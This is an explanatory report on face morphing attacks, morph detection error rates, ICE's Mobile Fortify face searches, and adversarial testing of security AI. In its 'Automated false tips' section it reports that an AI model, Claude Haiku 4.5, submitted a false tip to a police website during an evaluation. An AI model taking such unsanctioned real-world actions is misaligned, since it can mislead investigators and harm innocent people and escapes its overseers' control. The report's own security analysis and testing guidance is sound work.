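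Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Arc2Morph*, say identity checks are vulnerable to morphed photographs, which blend two people's faces, because many countries let applicants supply their own pictures instead of taking them under supervision. They add that a morph succeeds only if it looks to a human official like a flawless picture of the applicant and face recognition software matches it to both people.

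The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Face recognition software turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Many systems measure the similarity of two faces by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As an invented example, suppose that two unrelated people's arrows are at right angles, that two photographs of the same person typically score 0.8, and that the system accepts any score above 0.4. The arrow for an ideal half-and-half morph points midway between the two people, 45 degrees from each. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, well above 0.4, so the system would match the morph to either person.

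The agency could exclude this morph by raising the threshold above 0.71, but it would then start rejecting honest travellers with old passport photographs. Matching software has to tolerate ten years of ageing, new glasses and bad lighting, and this tolerance can also let a morph through. It helps to explain why better general accuracy has done so little to reduce the problem. Ngan told the May workshop that the morphing problem might go away by itself if developers concentrated on telling twins apart.

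People are not a dependable safeguard either. At the same workshop, David Robertson of the University of Strathclyde described a study in which untrained observers accepted just over two-thirds of half-and-half morphs as pictures of the fraudster. Teaching them about morphs improved this by only 10 percent, and other studies have found that people who check faces for a living do no better, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*. Robertson recommends choosing officers with an unusual natural talent for recognising unfamiliar faces. That seems more promising than more training, although there may not be enough of them to staff every desk.

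Di Domenico and colleagues compared morphs using morphing attack potential, a measure recommended by a 2025 international standard. It is the percentage of morphs that match both people in at least a set number of live photographs and on at least a set number of recognition systems. A morph that matches repeatedly on several systems is a serious threat, whereas a single match might be a fluke. One of their test sets used 612 live photographs of 60 people, taken at real border gates at sites including Lisbon and Athens airports. They found that their AI-generated morphs were about as effective as those made with older blending techniques, which researchers had long regarded as the hardest to deal with. The test favoured the attacker by pairing people who already looked alike, and the measure does not account for checks by an official or a morph detector.

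Nobody knows how many morphs are in circulation. Ngan and Grother cite a few known cases, including German activists who got a photomontage into a passport in 2018, and say that known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work. An agency without a detector would probably find few morphs even if they were common.

### Detecting a morph from one image or two

A single-image detector searches only the suspect photograph for traces of blending, such as odd skin texture or irregularities around the eyes and nostrils. A passport office can use this kind of detector on an application, when the office may have no other picture of the person. A two-image detector compares the suspect photograph with one that the agency trusts, usually a live picture taken at the border. In the invented example, it would look for the gap between a morph's score of 0.71 and the usual 0.8, though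 most detectors use more information than a single score.

Ngan and Grother report that single-image detectors do well on morphs from programs whose output was in their training data, but often very poorly on others. Two-image detectors are more consistent because they rely mainly on identity and less on the traces a particular program leaves. Their main difficulty is that ageing, injury or a poor photograph can also give an honest traveller an unusually low score.

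Three studies from 2026 show how well both methods now perform. Ramachandra (2026), in *R-FLoRA*, trained a single-image detector on one collection of faces, tuned it on another, and tested it on two that were not used for either. Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, tested a two-image method that needs no training. Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026), in *Printed and Scanned*, tested how printing and scanning the photographs affected eight existing single-image detectors. The table gives equal error rates. This is the error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs a detector misses equals the share of genuine photographs it falsely flags, and guessing would give 50%.

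| Study | Type of detector | Test images | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Two-image | FEI Morph Version 2, digital | 1.2% when the second person uses the passport; 12% when the applicant does |
| Ramachandra | Single-image | Morphs of faces from the FRLL collection, digital | 7.1% |
| Ramachandra | Single-image | Morphs of faces from the MS40 collection, digital | 15.3% |
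| Paulo and colleagues | Eight single-image detectors, average | SYN-MAD22, digital | 11.0% |
| Paulo and colleagues | The same eight | SYN-MAD22, printed and scanned | About 42% |

An equal error rate can make a detector look more useful than it is. If Ramachandra's detector were set to catch 99% of morphs, it would falsely flag 18% of genuine photographs in one collection and 43% in the other. It still did better than the nine other methods in the comparison.

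Jin and colleagues' method blends the passport photograph with the live one and measures how much closer the result is to the live face. In the invented example, the score would rise more for a morph (from 0.71 to 0.92) than for an honest traveller (from 0.8 to about 0.95). If real faces followed this simple geometry, the increase would depend only on the original score, and blending would add no information. The results suggest that it adds some. On the FEI images, the original score alone had an overall equal error rate of 11%. The new score reduced this to between 7% and 9% with two of the three blending techniques tested, but increased it to 17% with the third.

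The result also depends on whether the applicant or the second person is in front of the camera. Some of the FEI morphs contain only 30% of the second person's face, so they look very much like the applicant. With the blending technique used for the table, a detector set to miss only 1% of morphs would falsely flag about 4% of honest people at the border, where the second person appears. At the issuing office, where the applicant appears, it would falsely flag 56%. A two-image detector is therefore more useful at the border, although the passport has been issued by then.

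### Printing and scanning

Paulo and colleagues' result is the most worrying of the three. In some countries, applicants hand in a printed photograph, which the passport office scans. Printing turns the image into a pattern of tiny dots and scanning adds noise, so many of the traces that a single-image detector relies on disappear or change.

All eight detectors got worse. The best, SelfMAD++, went from an equal error rate of 1% to about 7–8%. The worst, FD-MAD, went from 5% to more than 75%, so it generally rated the morphs as more genuine than the real photographs. Paulo, Proença and Neves had developed FD-MAD themselves, so they had no obvious reason to understate its performance. Scanning at a higher resolution made almost no difference, and a second scanner gave similar results, but they used only one printer.

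Printing and scanning the morphs did not make them less useful to an attacker. At a threshold with a 0.1% false match rate, four face recognition systems matched both people to between 71% and 99% of the digital morphs, depending on the system and the type of morph. After printing and scanning at the higher resolution, the range was 81% to more than 99%.

None of the detectors had seen printed photographs in training, and Paulo and colleagues expect that training on real or simulated ones would recover part of the loss. The problem matters less in the many countries that now accept only digital images, which is partly why Ramachandra tested only those. An assessor should find out which kind of photograph an issuing office receives and disregard results for the other kind.

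Two-image detectors may do better. In a benchmark run by a University of Bologna laboratory, one such detector had an equal error rate of 4.8% on printed and scanned images (BioLab's *Result of algorithm MagFace 1 on DMAD-SOTAMD_P&S-1.0*). The same page lists no false alarms when the detector misses 1% of morphs, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.8%, so that rate is a rough guide at best. Jin and colleagues have not yet tested their method on printed images.

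These studies also overlap more than they seem to. The genuine photographs in SYN-MAD22 come from FRLL, a set of London portraits that Ramachandra and Jin and colleagues also used. The tests include thousands of morphs but only a few hundred genuine studio portraits, so they provide little evidence of how often a detector would wrongly flag the photographs that ordinary people submit.

### False alerts when morphs are rare

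NIST runs the main independent test of morph detectors, using images that developers have never seen. Its *FATE MORPH*, last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they falsely flag 0.3% of genuine photographs. At the May workshop, Ngan said that one of the leading two-image detectors would catch about 72% of morphs at a looser setting that falsely flags 1% of genuine photographs.

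Whether that is good enough depends on how rare morphs are. Suppose that a million travellers pass through a border and ten of them carry a morph. A detector that catches 80% of morphs and falsely flags 1% of everyone else gives these (invented) results:

| | Travellers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a morph | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| With a genuine photograph | 999,990 | about 10,000 | about 989,990 |

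Only about one alert in 1,250 is correct. If an officer spends five minutes on each, the agency uses more than 800 hours of staff time to find eight people, or roughly 100 hours per person. As with baggage alarms, officers will soon expect the next alert to be false. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% would catch two more morphs but leave the 10,000 false alerts unchanged, so at a border the false alarm rate usually matters more than the detection rate.

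Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports that experts consider miss and false alarm rates of 2% good enough for operational use, and that the best algorithms are close to these rates on low-quality morphs. In the example, a 2% false alarm rate would produce 20,000 false alerts. This may be acceptable in a passport office that can ask for another photograph, but it seems unworkable at a busy gate.

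The false alerts would also affect the same people repeatedly. Someone whose passport photograph the software wrongly flags could be stopped on every trip for up to ten years, until the passport expires, unless the agency records that an officer has cleared the photograph.

A second check can reduce the burden. If another detector with the same error rates examined only the flagged travellers, and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 6 morphs and 100 honest travellers would still be flagged. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a person who has aged a lot may fail both checks. Ngan and Grother recommend taking a better live photograph at secondary inspection and comparing it with both the first live photograph and the passport photograph. If the two live photographs match each other well but both match a recent passport photograph badly, the passport should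 be examined more closely. Officers can also compare moles, scars and ears, or check a fingerprint if the passport contains one.

A passport office can set its detection threshold by how many flagged applications its staff can investigate. If it receives 20,000 applications a day and can investigate 60, it has to choose a threshold that falsely flags no more than 0.3%, and accept however many morphs that setting misses. It may also be cheaper to use the searches many offices already run, which compare each new photograph with those of past applicants. A morph may show up in these searches as an unusually strong resemblance to two different people. Early results are promising for renewals, where the applicant's previous photographs are on file.

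Adding a morph detector to an automated gate increases the number of honest travellers whom the gate rejects. Ngan and Grother note that an agency might compensate by making the face matching less strict, which would make it easier for an ordinary impostor to use a stolen passport. Such impostors may well be more common than travellers with morphs. Ngan and Grother also suggest skipping morph detection for passports from countries that take the photograph themselves. If those countries accounted for 70% of travellers, the false alerts in the example would fall from 10,000 to 3,000, and the agency would probably miss few extra morphs.

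Ngan proposes running detectors in the background for now and investigating flagged cases afterwards. Nobody would miss a flight because of a flag, and the agency would get its first real estimate of how common morphs are. Until it has one, any choice of threshold is partly a guess. The drawback is that a person carrying a morph will already have crossed the border by the time the case is investigated.

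### Taking the photograph at enrolment

A passport office can prevent most morphs by taking the photograph itself. Ngan and Grother describe supervised live capture as one of the most effective defences, since the applicant has no chance to edit the image. Live capture also doesn't depend on recognising the latest morphing technique and produces no false alerts at the border.

Live capture also makes later checks more reliable. German biometrics researcher Johannes Merkle has argued for replacing printed photographs with an identity check at enrolment, partly because it would help later two-image detection, according to Biometric Update's *Better policy not just innovation will protect against biometric morph attacks*.

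The main drawback is travel, because every applicant has to appear in person, including people who live abroad or hours from an office. The agency also needs cameras and staff at each location. Certified photographers in town halls or post offices would shorten the journeys, but the agency would have to train and vet them and make sure the pictures reach it directly. The added burden is much smaller in countries that already take applicants' fingerprints, because they have to appear in person anyway.

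Unattended photo booths cost less to staff but are less trustworthy. An applicant could hold up a tablet showing a morph, so a booth needs liveness detection as well as protection against tampering. Germany has accepted only biometric photographs for official documents since May 2025, according to Biometric Update, and has installed enrolment kiosks in municipal offices with presentation attack detection for faces and fingerprints.

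Even a country that switches completely to live capture has to wait for its old passports to expire. If passports last ten years and people renew them at a steady rate, half of those with applicant-supplied photographs will still be valid five years after the switch. A border agency also has to accept passports from countries that have not switched, and an attacker who can choose between nationalities will avoid the countries that have. Live capture therefore does little for a country's own border until other countries adopt it too. A detector at the gate works on every passport straight away, but it also raises false alerts.

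Live capture also can't stop someone from using their own face to apply for a passport in another person's name. The photograph would be unaltered and would match the traveller at every gate. To prevent this, the passport office has to check the birth certificate or other document the applicant brings, and search its records for the same face under a different name.

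## Assessing face searches and other police tools

Police often run face searches with a poor photograph of someone who doesn't know about the search, whereas a passport office searching its records for an applicant's face has a good photograph and an applicant who knows about the check. An investigator may start with a frame from a shop's security camera, taken from above in bad light. An immigration agent in the street can take a new photograph, but the person may be turning away or in handcuffs.

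In a police face search, the software has to search everyone on file because nobody has claimed an identity for it to check and there is no passenger list to narrow the gallery, as there is for a flight. If the person in the image is not on file, every match the software returns is wrong.

Mistakes are also harder to correct. A traveller rejected by a gate knows something has gone wrong and can show an officer other documents. But someone whose face an investigator has searched may not find out until after an arrest, if ever.

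### Why the size of the gallery matters

The expected number of false matches in a search is the false match rate for one comparison multiplied by the number of other people's images in the gallery. Suppose that the software wrongly matches one in 100 million pairs of different faces, which is a thousand times stricter than the 1 in 100,000 of the earlier examples. If the comparisons are independent, the results are:

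| Images searched | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (a boarding gate) | 0.000003 | 0.0003% |
| 200 million | 2 | 86% |
| 250 million | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1.2 billion | 12 | More than 99.99% |

The three large galleries correspond to figures that journalists have reported for ICE's apps. Bloomberg News reported the 1.2 billion figure, which covers the government databases behind Mobile Fortify. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* takes its figure from the app's user manuals. Raw Story's *'Recipe for disaster'* gives 250 million for a related app for local police. Some of these figures may count everything the government stores, and others only what an app searches. An assessor should find out how many images a search covers, since the answer could change the expected number of false matches sixfold.

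Real systems depart from this arithmetic. If the comparisons were not independent, the average would still be 12, but the false matches would cluster. One person might falsely match 40 other people, perhaps because many relatives are on file, while others matched none. Many people also have several photographs in the gallery, so a dozen false matches might show only four or five individuals.

The false match rate varies from person to person. In a 2019 study, NIST found that many algorithms' rates differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Software confuses two people of the same sex, similar age and shared ancestry more often than two people chosen at random. A young Guatemalan woman's risk of a false match therefore depends largely on how many other young Central American women are in the gallery, and an immigration database may contain many.

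Operators can set the software to return only the highest-scoring candidates. This works fairly well for people who are on file, because their own photograph will usually score highest, but if the person is not on file, the top match will be someone else.

Suppose an agency sets the threshold so strictly that only 5% of people not on file get a false match. With 1.2 billion images, that requires a false match rate of about 1 in 24 billion per comparison. If agents scan 100,000 people and a fifth of them are not on file, 1,000 people will still match a stranger. The strict threshold will also cause the agency to miss more of the people who are on file. DHS has published neither a threshold nor an error rate for Mobile Fortify, so outsiders cannot replace these invented numbers with real ones.

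### What Mobile Fortify searches

ICE told its deportation officers in a leaked email to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Agents had used it more than 100,000 times by January 2026, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago described in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

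According to the complaint, the app draws on CBP's Traveler Verification Service, Border Patrol's enforcement databases and the Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT), the government's largest store of biometric records. 404 Media reports that it also uses data from the State Department, the FBI and the states, and that ICE could add commercial databases later. DHS confirmed in its January inventory that the matching software comes from the Japanese company NEC. Biometric Update notes that trusted traveller programs rely on the same CBP systems.

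CBP spent years on pilots, rulemaking and privacy reviews for its border checks and lets US citizens decline to be photographed, but Mobile Fortify has no such option. According to DHS's privacy analysis, agents are allowed to scan people regardless of citizenship, and the department keeps all photographs for 15 years, including those that match nobody.

The best-documented misidentification happened in Oregon in 2025. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that agents scanned a detained woman twice and the app returned two different names, both wrong. The Biggish's *DHS facial recognition app scans citizens without consent, lacks identity verification capability*, a second-hand account based on WIRED's reporting, adds that she was in handcuffs and that an agent repositioned her head between photographs. The first result was a "maybe" and the second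 a "possible". The agent testified to not knowing which was correct.

The app can also fail to find a match. In footage of farm workers being arrested in Oregon, an agent says that Mobile Fortify "couldn't find him" after an apparent scan of one man's face, according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE’s Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. The man may not have been on file, or the software may have missed him, and an agent in the street cannot tell which.

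Comparing one woman's two wrong names with 100,000 uses of the app reveals almost nothing about its error rate. Her case became public because an official testified about it. People whom agents scan and release may never learn what name the app returned, and DHS does not publish a count of corrected matches.

### How much weight agents give a match

404 Media reports that ICE has told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE had indicated that officers may ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app identifies the person as an alien. *ICE's Reckless Reliance on Facial Recognition Puts Us All In Danger* (Laperruque, 2025) calls this grossly irresponsible. DHS has said little in public. When questioned in October 2025, it said it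 would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods".

ICE has a reasonable argument for not treating a birth certificate as conclusive, because it has no photograph. It shows that someone with that name was born a citizen, but not that the holder is that person. A face match is also inconclusive, because it connects a person to a record only by resemblance. When the two disagree, an officer has reason to check further, for example with fingerprints, but no basis for treating either as definitive.

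A quick search can also help the person stopped. In Chicago, agents handcuffed Jesus Gutierrez, who had said he was a US citizen but had no identification, and put him in an unmarked vehicle. They scanned his face, confirmed his citizenship and released him, according to the Illinois complaint. Without the app, he might have waited longer. But the agents detained him before they knew who he was, and Biometric Update reports that Illinois objects to this order of events.

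Many police departments have written rules that are stricter than ICE's reported practice. Dermot Shea, then New York's police commissioner, called a match "merely a lead". Under Philadelphia's policy, a candidate is not a positive identification, and Los Angeles, Detroit and Orlando have similar rules. More than half a dozen states have put this principle into law, according to Laperruque, who adds that police far too often break their own rules.

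According to The Biggish, agents in Oregon had reasons besides the match for holding the woman, including that she spoke Spanish and was with people they suspected of being noncitizens. Neither fact helps show which, if either, of the two names was hers.

ICE and CBP's face-recognition app can suggest who someone might be, but an agent has to confirm the person's identity. In that sense, WIRED's headline, reproduced in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP’s Face-Recognition App Can’t Actually Verify Who People Are*, is correct.

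### The extension to local police

Under the 287(g) program, state and local officers carry out some immigration duties for ICE. CBP released a face-scanning app for them, Mobile Identify, in autumn 2025. Just Futures Law (2026), an immigrant rights group, reports that the app was no longer available in Google's app store by February 2026, and that it was unclear whether any department was using it.

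In June 2026, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed an internal document about another app, the ICE Task Force Module. The app might go to every department in the 287(g) program, which covered 1,220 departments in 32 states and two territories. The document is a privacy threshold analysis, a short form that DHS uses to decide whether a tool needs a fuller privacy review. According to the document, officers will scan some US citizens, and the retention period is 15 years, the same as for Mobile Fortify.

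It is unclear whether this is still only a plan. The document gives a launch date of 24 September 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, and Michigan Public's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026) reports in its headline that some officers already have it. There is no public count of how many of the 1,220 departments use it.

ICE says the app's purpose is to verify the identity of an operation's target and, if warranted, investigate the person's immigration status. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* says the app will help officers determine whether someone is removable from the country. Nathan Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union objected that local officers have no training for immigration decisions and that the system is known to produce false matches. It is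 unclear how anyone could challenge a wrong result or whether outsiders could audit the searches.

The Mobile Identify app reportedly gave officers no detailed information about the person, only an instruction to contact ICE or let the person go. This protects privacy because local officers do not see the person's immigration file, but it also means they cannot notice that the photograph on file shows somebody else or that the recorded age is 20 years too high. The app would have removed the human check when it was most useful, unless ICE staff compared the photographs themselves.

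More users mean more phones that could be lost and more accounts to secure. An assessment of Mobile Fortify that covers only federal agents would leave out most of the people who may soon be able to search the same records.

### Court rulings and policy changes

A 2023 DHS directive required bias testing of face recognition and oversight by the department's privacy and civil rights offices. It also let citizens opt out of uses outside law enforcement. Laperruque says the department's policies forbade treating a match as a definitive identification when deciding whether to detain someone. According to the Illinois complaint, DHS rescinded the directive by 14 February 2025, before agents began using Mobile Fortify. According to The European's *Facial recognition is leaving the US border*, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported later in 2025 that the department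 could not confirm whether the directive was still in force.

A policy that DHS published in 2023 may no longer bind anyone, so an assessor should ask ICE for its agents' current instructions. The department's general AI directive is not a dependable substitute for the 2023 policy, because the chief AI officer has been able to waive any of the directive's requirements since September 2026.

WIRED reported in February 2026 that DHS also wants to combine its agencies' face, fingerprint and iris searches in a single system for both identity checks and investigations. The plan could take years because old records may need to be converted first, but it would give more agencies access to larger galleries.

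The courts have settled little. State of Illinois and City of Chicago's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged a "Biometric Scanning Policy" along with warrantless arrests, tear gas and other practices in the Chicago immigration campaign. On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the right to bring it. Miller (2026) reports in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* that they had sued in January, after many agents had left Illinois. Ellis wrote that she "does not condone" the government's actions, and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file again.

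The ruling therefore leaves open whether the face scans are lawful. Focal News' *Federal Judge Dismisses Illinois and Chicago Lawsuit Over Operation Midway Blitz* (2026) reports that Ellis urged the plaintiffs, when they refile, to focus on policies the government is actively enforcing. The scanning claim might survive if Illinois can show that agents still use the app in the state.

According to Truthout, a judge in Oregon ruled in February that the farm workers' arrests were unlawful and that agents in the state could no longer make arrests without warrants. Truthout does not suggest that the ruling restricts face searches.

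Other cases concern people who watched immigration agents at work. Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* reports that a complaint in Maine alleges agents used phones to scan observers' faces and licence plates. Three people who sued in July 2026 say that DHS illegally recorded them and then revoked their trusted traveller status, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). These are allegations, but *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening, so a mistaken identification could presumably reach it too.

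### Deliberate evasion

The app in the Oregon case made an ordinary error, without any attack, and agents went ahead anyway. An attacker can exploit the same weaknesses, but there is much less evidence of deliberate attacks on police searches than of ordinary mistakes.

People have long covered their faces to avoid identification, so **evasion** in the broad sense is an observed threat. Worn items designed to mislead face recognition software have worked in studies, but no public case shows anyone using one against Mobile Fortify. A failed search is weak evidence of attempted evasion, because a bad photograph or a missing record can also make a search fail.

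If someone tries to evade a face search during a street encounter, the agent can see a disguise, take another photograph or fall back on fingerprints, though fingerprints can identify only people whose prints are on file. In one encounter described in the Illinois complaint, agents ordered a man to remove his hat before they photographed him. An investigator with old security footage has none of these options, so evasion is a bigger concern in investigations after the event.

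### False records in the gallery

A face search can correctly match a photograph and still return a false name. This happens when someone has used their own photograph to obtain a passport or visa in another person's name. A more accurate algorithm makes this error more likely, because it finds the record more reliably.

False identities in official records are an **observed** problem, and so are morphed photographs, as the German activists' passport showed in 2018. Police search galleries that include photographs from passport and visa applications, so a false record that the issuing office accepts can later mislead agents who had no part in that decision. Clerical mistakes can mislead them too.

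An intruder or a corrupt employee could also alter a record directly, for instance by attaching a wanted person's photograph to a clean identity, or an innocent person's photograph to an arrest warrant. For DHS's face galleries, this remains a **proposed** attack with no publicly known case. Unlike poisoning a model through a supplier, it would leave the software working normally, so accuracy tests would not detect it. Logging every change to a record would help, as would requiring two people to approve a change of photograph or name.

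Street scans could also add errors. DHS keeps the photographs for 15 years but has not said clearly whether later searches include them. If they do, and DHS stored the Oregon woman's picture under one of the wrong names, her next scan might match that picture almost perfectly. An agent would see a strong match and have no sign that the name came from an earlier mistake.

### Fabricated images offered as evidence

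AI can produce a convincing picture of an event that never happened. In September 2025, a California judge threw out a civil housing case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted a deepfake video of a witness. That autumn, several US police departments warned about emergency calls over cruder fakes, AI-generated pictures of a stranger in the house that teenagers had sent their parents as a prank.

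Someone could also send investigators a fabricated picture of a suspect to frame a particular person or waste the investigators' time. A face search makes this worse because it can return real people even when the face is invented. If the software treated an invented face like a real one, searching 1.2 billion images at the assumed false match rate would produce about 12 false matches. As far as the public record shows, a deliberate attack of this kind on a DHS face search is only **proposed**.

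Honest users can also mislead a face search by using AI to sharpen a blurred face. These tools fill in details that the camera did not record, and the search may then match the invented details. Investigators should search the original image and keep any enhanced version separate.

The best protection against a fabrication is to get the file from the camera's owner and look for the same event on a second camera. Software that detects AI-generated images may help investigators decide which pictures to check this way, but passing the detector is not enough to make a picture evidence.

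### Automated false tips

During testing in July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, though nobody had set out to deceive the police. Anthropic described the incident in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on actions its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal work.

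The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the impact of the incidents it reported minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Their complaint is fair, because a plausible tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person in those two months.

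The incident shows that a model can find, fill in and submit a police form without anyone intending it to. It does not show that a false tip can mislead detectives, since this one evidently did not. A deliberate campaign of AI-written tips against a police force is still mostly a **proposed** threat, but people have automated malicious false reports before. Motherboard reported in April 2023 that an account called Torswats was using computer-generated voices to phone in bomb threats and false reports of shootings.

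Many fake tips together may do more damage than any single convincing one. Suppose a tip line gets 200 genuine messages a day and an attacker adds 5,000 AI-generated ones. If a filter stops 95% of the fakes, 250 still reach detectives. At ten minutes per tip, detectives would spend almost 42 hours a day on the fakes, more than on the genuine tips. A stricter filter would save time but might discard a message from a real witness.

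Agencies could use any tip to decide where to look, but require independent evidence before stopping or searching anyone because of it. This rule is better than asking for contact details before giving a tip high priority, because some witnesses need anonymity. Detectives should not count 50 tips that name the same suspect as 50 witnesses, because one machine may have produced them all.

### Who bears the harm

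An error at a border gate usually delays the traveller by a few minutes, but a false match in a street search can lead to the detention of someone with no connection to the record that the app found. The family may not know where the person is. If police were looking for a dangerous offender, that offender remains free while they question the wrong person.

Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that Black migrants are both more exposed to face searches and more likely to suffer errors. These effects multiply, so if agents scan the members of one group four times as often as everyone else and the software wrongly matches them twice as often per scan, each member has eight times the usual risk of a false match.

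The evidence for greater exposure is stronger than the evidence about this software. Gurmu and colleagues describe agents scanning people, including in places the agents assumed to be immigrant spaces, during a campaign in Minnesota that led to an estimated 4,000 arrests. On accuracy, they link to a 2018 study of programs that guess a person's gender, which is a different task from matching faces. NIST's 2019 results support their concern more directly, but NEC's current algorithm may behave differently. DHS could settle the question by publishing false match rates for each group at the threshold agents use.

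US citizens also bear some of the harm. In Aurora, Illinois, Border Patrol agents stopped two teenagers near a high school. When one said he was a citizen but had no identification, an agent asked another agent, "Can you do facial?" Even if the search identifies the teenager correctly, his photograph stays in a federal database until he is in his thirties.

Supreme Court Justice Brett Kavanaugh defended immigration stops in 2025 by arguing that citizens and lawful residents would be free to go after a brief encounter. Laperruque objects that this does not hold if agents trust a false match over the person's documents. The objection seems right, because the length of the encounter would then depend on the software's result.

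### What corroboration can and cannot correct

Corroboration means finding other evidence that the candidate is the right person. How much it helps depends on how many wrong candidates would also fit the evidence. Suppose that a search returns the right person and 12 strangers, in no useful order. The figures in this table are invented:

| Extra evidence | Share of the strangers it fits | Strangers left, on average | Chance that a remaining candidate is the right one |
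|---|---|---|---|
| An officer thinks the face looks similar | Nearly all | 12 | About 8% |
| The person speaks Spanish | Half | 6 | About 14% |
| A fingerprint or a reliable document | 1 in 100 | 0.12 | About 89% |

An officer's impression that a candidate looks like the person in the searched image adds little, because the software has already selected candidates for that resemblance. For the same reason, a witness who picks the candidate from a set of photographs may only be confirming that the software found a good likeness.

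This happened to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches. A face search had returned his old driver's licence photograph, and a security contractor who had seen only footage of the theft then picked him out of a photo lineup. Both pieces of evidence rested on his resemblance to the thief. A phone record or a receipt placing Williams elsewhere would have been an independent check on the match. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a face search alone, or on a lineup that directly follows one.

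Corroboration also has to come from outside the record that produced the match. If someone enrolled under a false name, their fingerprints and photograph may both lead to that name, but this proves only that both came from the same person. The agent would need something the fraudster did not supply, such as the real person's birth record or an interview with someone who knows the real person.

Corroborating matches does not reveal the ones a search missed. If a wanted person's photograph scores below the threshold, the agent has no candidate to investigate and will probably let the person go. Requiring agents to treat matches as leads therefore protects innocent people from false matches but does not protect against evasion. To find missed matches, an agency has to repeat some searches with better photographs or fingerprints, which it can justify only when it has a separate reason to suspect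 the person.

The check also comes too late to prevent the stop. An agent can follow the rule and still hold an innocent person for two hours while trying to confirm a match. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, led a coalition that asked DHS to end the use of face recognition in the field. A less drastic rule would require agents to have a lawful reason for a stop before they scan anyone, and independent evidence of identity before they prolong the stop because of a match. Agents would lose some speed and would sometimes have to release a person the app had identified correctly.

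## Testing a system against attack

An agency that buys a bag detector or a face matcher usually knows how often the system makes mistakes on ordinary bags and photographs. It can learn how often the system fails under attack only by having people try to fool it. The federal rules for high-impact AI require testing before deployment, but they don't require this kind of test.

Testing has six steps: define the threat model, choose the attack types, test the model alone, test it with its sensor, test the whole operation with staff, and repeat the tests after changes. Testing the model alone costs less than testing at a working checkpoint, so testers use the model results to decide which attacks are worth testing at an airport.

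### Fixing the threat model and choosing the attacks

A threat model is a written description of the attacker the testers will imitate. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, and a first draft needs only these three headings. For a bag detector, the attacker might be a passenger who wants to get a prohibited item through without an alarm, can pack the bag but not touch the scanner, and knows nothing about the software. A technician who can read the model's files needs a separate threat model and separate tests, because a detector that withstands the passenger could still fail against the technician.

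Before testing, the agency should also write down what counts as a successful attack and how many successes it would tolerate. The tolerable level of risk depends so much on the use that Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend one, so the agency has to set its own. If it waits for the results, it will be tempted to pick a level the product happens to meet.

Testers should choose attack types based on what attackers are likely to do, but they easily drift towards what they are used to testing. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared two TSA offices that ran covert tests, in which undercover staff try to get threat items past screening. One office consulted TSA's risk assessment, while the other relied largely on its managers' judgement. The 2016 risk assessment described 20 attacks through the expedited PreCheck lanes, but only one of the 30 scenarios that the second office selected for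 2017 involved such a lane. Its managers replied that they wanted to cover the whole range of screening procedures. That aim is reasonable, but they could have met it and still given more weight to the more likely threats.

The list of attacks for an AI system should include crude methods as well as computed ones. It should also cover several types of attack. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) found that defences often work only against particular attacks and that no single defence stops them all.

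### Testing the model alone

Testers begin by feeding altered images straight into the software. They can run thousands overnight and compare each altered image's score with the original's, so they know any change in the score comes from the alteration.

Testers should have full access to the model even if the attacker they are imitating would have none. Secrecy preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy in RAND's experiment, and testers with full access will find most weaknesses sooner than an outsider would. They can then repeat the successful attacks using only the knowledge that the threat model allows, to measure how much the attacker's ignorance protects the system.

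A successful attack at this stage reveals a weakness in the model, but not necessarily in the checkpoint. RAND's patches, for example, were much less effective once printed. If every attack fails, the testers have learned only that these attacks don't work on this version of the software.

### Testing the model with its sensor

Next, the testers put real objects or faces in front of the real scanner or camera to see whether an attack still works as a physical thing rather than a computer file. These tests take far longer, and the conditions are hard to control. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *PADetBench* that two photographs of the same car rarely have exactly the same viewing angle and shadows, and that these differences alone can affect a detector's output.

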